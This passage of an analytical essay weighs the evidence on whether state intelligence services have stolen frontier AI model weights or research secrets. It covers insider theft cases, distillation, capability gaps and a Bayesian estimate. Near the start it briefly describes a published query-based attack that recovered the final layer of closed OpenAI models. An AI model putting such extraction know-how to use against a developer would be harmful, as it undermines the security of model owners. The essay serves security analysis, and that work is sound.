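Researchers have also recovered parts of closed models by querying them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the final layer of two small, older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, apart from a mathematical ambiguity. They also recovered each model's width, meaning how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but did not publish the figure. OpenAI then changed its service to make the method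 harder to use.

These were real weights from a leading developer's models, taken without a break-in. But a single layer is not a working model, and nobody has shown that the method can extract the other layers.

China's developers have less need to steal architectures than anything else a laboratory holds, because they design good ones themselves. In 2024, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it answers and that American laboratories are free to copy. An intelligence service that learned the architecture of a new American model would still save its country's developers some experiments.

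### Research secrets

The best-known break-in at a frontier laboratory happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an online forum where employees discussed their latest work and had taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the break-in in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company would struggle to rule out a foreign intelligence service without help, since state hackers often pretend to be someone else. The public found out 15 months later, and only because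 people who knew about the break-in spoke to a newspaper.

Employees have also taken other secrets. Ding, an engineer, was convicted of stealing Google's AI trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The suit alleges ordinary commercial theft. In the OpenAI recording case, the criminal complaint does not say what Abdulrahman Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings, ABC News reported.

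People outside the laboratories have obtained know-how, including at least some that leading laboratories wanted to keep secret. No public case shows a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer receiving it. But insights leak so easily in conversation that it would be surprising if neither country's services had obtained any.

The speed at which Chinese companies catch up is weaker evidence of theft than it looks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek was trialing a similar model by November and released R1 in January 2025. But DeepSeek had published R1's main training technique, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out.

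### The case that someone has taken weights

Chinese and Russian intelligence services can mount large operations against a laboratory, and the laboratories don't claim they can stop them. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Hackers held Microsoft's signing key for an unknown period, possibly years, before anyone noticed, so a theft from a smaller and younger company could easily go undetected.

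China's motive is also strong. Gekker and colleagues say that stolen weights could erase years of a rival's technological advantage. Martin reported that the head of the MSS has publicly named Claude Mythos as a hacking risk. According to Constantin, the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, says foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from that message, but the claim is consistent with what is known about the aviation industry.

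If six laboratories each had a 1.5 per cent chance per year of losing a frontier model's weights to a state, the chance of at least one theft over the four years from 2023 to 2026 would be 1 − 0.985²⁴, or about 30 per cent. At 0.5 per cent per year it would be 11 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would be 71 per cent. All three yearly rates are invented, but nothing in the public record rules any of them out. RAND's percentages aren't enough to choose among them, because they leave out how often anyone attempts a theft.

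This argument is about the opportunity for theft. Testimony from someone who had seen signs of a theft would be better evidence, so the warnings from people inside the industry deserve close examination.

### What insiders have said

After the forum intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says the memo was part of the reason, but the company denies this.

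In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published that June, Aschenbrenner predicted that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. He worried more about algorithmic secrets than about the weights of the models that existed then. His account of one laboratory's habits is worth taking seriously because he knew the laboratory from the inside, but he reported no theft of weights.

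The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in March 2024, saying he assumed that China had fully penetrated the American laboratories and was downloading their research and code every night. He gave no evidence. In 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, argued that every large American AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Their work is about weaknesses and is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

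Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. In October he said he was 90 per cent sure that there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The remark appears to come from the PBD Podcast, an American interview show. Coxon also said that China was able to steal information and technology from American AI companies.

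Coxon's 90 per cent is the estimated chance that spies are present, not that anyone has taken the weights. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy implies a chance of about 0.23 per cent per person, if the risks are independent. The chance of at least one spy among 50 people with access to the weights is then about 11 per cent (1 − 0.9977⁵⁰), and that spy would still have to copy the file. An intelligence service that concentrated on those 50 people would have a better chance, but someone could still accept Coxon's figure and think a theft of weights unlikely.

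Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares vested, according to *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026). He therefore does not stand to gain if his statements raise the company's value. But his short time there also gave him little chance to learn about its security, and he was a researcher, not a counterintelligence officer. His figure is best treated as an informed outsider's guess about a question that the laboratories' own security teams can't answer with confidence.

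### No stolen model has surfaced

Nobody has found a stolen frontier model in use. If thieves released what they took, this would be strong evidence against theft, because copied models are fairly easy to recognise.

In 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Users noticed that it could read characters from ancient Chinese bamboo strips. The developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese open-weight model, had used unpublished data to train their model to do this, and Llama3-V made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

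Comparing models' weights can also reveal copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI said that patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE were too similar to those in one of Alibaba's Qwen models to be a coincidence. Huawei denied the accusation. Alibaba had published its model for anyone to download, so the dispute was about credit and licences. A laboratory could compare its closed model in the same way with a public model it suspects is a copy.

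This makes it unlikely that a Chinese company has published a lightly altered copy of Claude or GPT. But investigators would have nothing to compare if a hacking unit ran a stolen model only on its own servers.

Chinese military researchers don't seem to have had access to a secret American model in 2024. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama with only 13 billion weights. They probably wouldn't have chosen it if they had a much better model. This doesn't rule out a theft, because they were academics who published their work, and an intelligence service would have kept a stolen model away from them.

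### Why distil a model you already have?

Chinese developers have put much effort into distilling American models. A company that had Claude's weights would not need false accounts, because it could query its own copy. The distillation campaigns are therefore good evidence that the companies behind them did not have the current weights of the models they were querying.

They are much weaker evidence about the Chinese state. The MSS might have a model and not share it. Every engineer who worked with the stolen file could talk, and a company that sells abroad could lose its foreign customers if the theft came out. Even a company that had received stolen weights might continue to distil, because its copy would soon be out of date and the distillation would explain why its model sounded like Claude.

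Secrecy explains the absence of a stolen model better if the thief was a military or hacking unit than if the theft was meant to help Chinese companies catch up. The MSS does sometimes steal for industry. Xu Yanjun's operation collected aircraft-engine secrets that would have been useless unless the ministry passed them to manufacturers. If it had obtained a frontier model in 2024 or 2025, it would have had a strong reason to let at least one developer learn from it.

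### What the gap between the models shows

Chinese models still trail American ones, which would be surprising if China had stolen the best American model. Estimates of the gap vary depending on who measures it and how.

In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model, had just matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision. A month later, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Moonshot as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

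By December, Sebastian Raschka had calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking skills. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because two models can have nearly the same test score even if one reached it half a year earlier, and a developer can catch up in coding before it does in hacking.

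Without any theft, one would expect a gap of a few months, since Chinese developers can learn from published research and distillation but have fewer chips. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data it needs to compete at the frontier.

But a gap of a few months is also compatible with theft. Suppose a Chinese company received stolen weights on the day an American model came out, then spent four months using them to train its own model, which nobody would recognise as derived from the original. To outsiders, that model would seem about four months behind. A narrowing gap doesn't point to theft either, since better distillation or research would also narrow it.

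The published comparisons also leave out models that either side keeps private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good models it hadn't released. American laboratories certainly have such models. If a Chinese company had stolen one and put it on sale, its product would probably have been far ahead of everything else on the public market. No Chinese product has had that large a lead, which is decent evidence that no company has stolen and sold such a model, but a stolen model used in secret wouldn't show up in these comparisons.

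### How much silence should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the absence of a confirmed theft should change someone's mind. It needs two numbers. The prior, p, is the chance that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, judged before considering the silence. The other number, q, is the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If there was no theft, assume that there would certainly be no confirmed report of one. The chance of a theft, given the silence, is then:

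p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

If the prior probability of a theft is 30 per cent, and a theft would have had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, then 300 of 1,000 imagined worlds contain a theft. It becomes public in 60 of them and stays hidden in 240. Adding the 700 worlds without a theft gives 940 in which no theft is publicly known, and one has occurred in 240 of these, or about 26 per cent. On these assumptions, years without a public case have lowered the estimate by only four or five percentage points.

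| Prior chance of a theft | 20% chance it would be public | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | 65% | 54% | 32% |

Two people who initially put the probability that weights have been stolen at 10 and 70 per cent will still disagree after considering the lack of public reports, unless they think that thefts nearly always become public. If a theft has only a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower either estimate only slightly. Anyone defending a low estimate has to argue either that theft was unlikely to begin with or that it would be very hard to keep secret.

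There are reasons to think q is low. Google's loss became public in March 2024, about 22 months after Ding began copying documents, even though he had been advertising his plans to investors. A laboratory that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet, either by choice, as OpenAI did with the forum intrusion, or because the government asked it to. But these companies leak a lot, and many employees would want the public to know about such a serious theft.

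Thefts also take time to become public, so the lack of public reports is better evidence about the models of 2023 than about those of 2025 and 2026, which matter more. Suppose 40 per cent of thefts eventually come out, half of those within two years and half of the remainder in each later two-year period. A theft three years ago would then have a 26 per cent chance of being public by now, and a theft one year ago a 12 per cent chance.

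The other arguments against a theft can go into the same calculation. Suppose the distillation campaigns were 90 per cent likely if no state had stolen weights and 75 per cent likely if one had. Suppose also that the gap between the models was 80 per cent likely without a theft and 72 per cent likely with one. Together these observations multiply the odds of a theft by 0.75 (75/90 × 72/80), which lowers the estimate from 26 to about 20 per cent. This slightly overstates the evidence against a theft, because distillation is one cause of the present gap and the two observations are therefore not independent.

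A probability of 10 to 40 per cent that weights have already been taken seems defensible, and there is no good reason to be more precise. Estimating a probability for research secrets would be pointless, since courts and newspapers have already documented losses, but how much has reached Beijing or Moscow remains an open question.

### What would change the estimate

Some observations would move the estimate much further than another year of silence:

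- A criminal case that named an intelligence officer and a file of weights would come close to settling the matter, as Xu's trial did for aircraft engines. A defector's documents could do the same.
- A laboratory might find its own hidden mark, or the statistical pattern of its weights, in a model that someone else was running.
- Investigators might catch a state's hackers using a model with abilities that only an unreleased American model had. They would have to rule out the possibility that the hackers were running it on the laboratory's own servers.
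- Chinese companies might suddenly stop distilling a leading American model while their own models continued to improve in the same ways. This would raise the estimate only slightly, because better defences against distillation could have the same effect.
- A well-sourced newspaper report, without official confirmation, would count for a lot. If such a report were six times as likely to appear after a real theft as without one, it would raise an estimate of 26 per cent to about 67 per cent.
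- A thorough search that found nothing would lower the estimate. If outside investigators with full access to the laboratories' logs could detect 70 per cent of past thefts, a clean result would bring 26 per cent down to about 9 per cent. They would need logs that go back far enough, and ones that the thief had not been able to edit.
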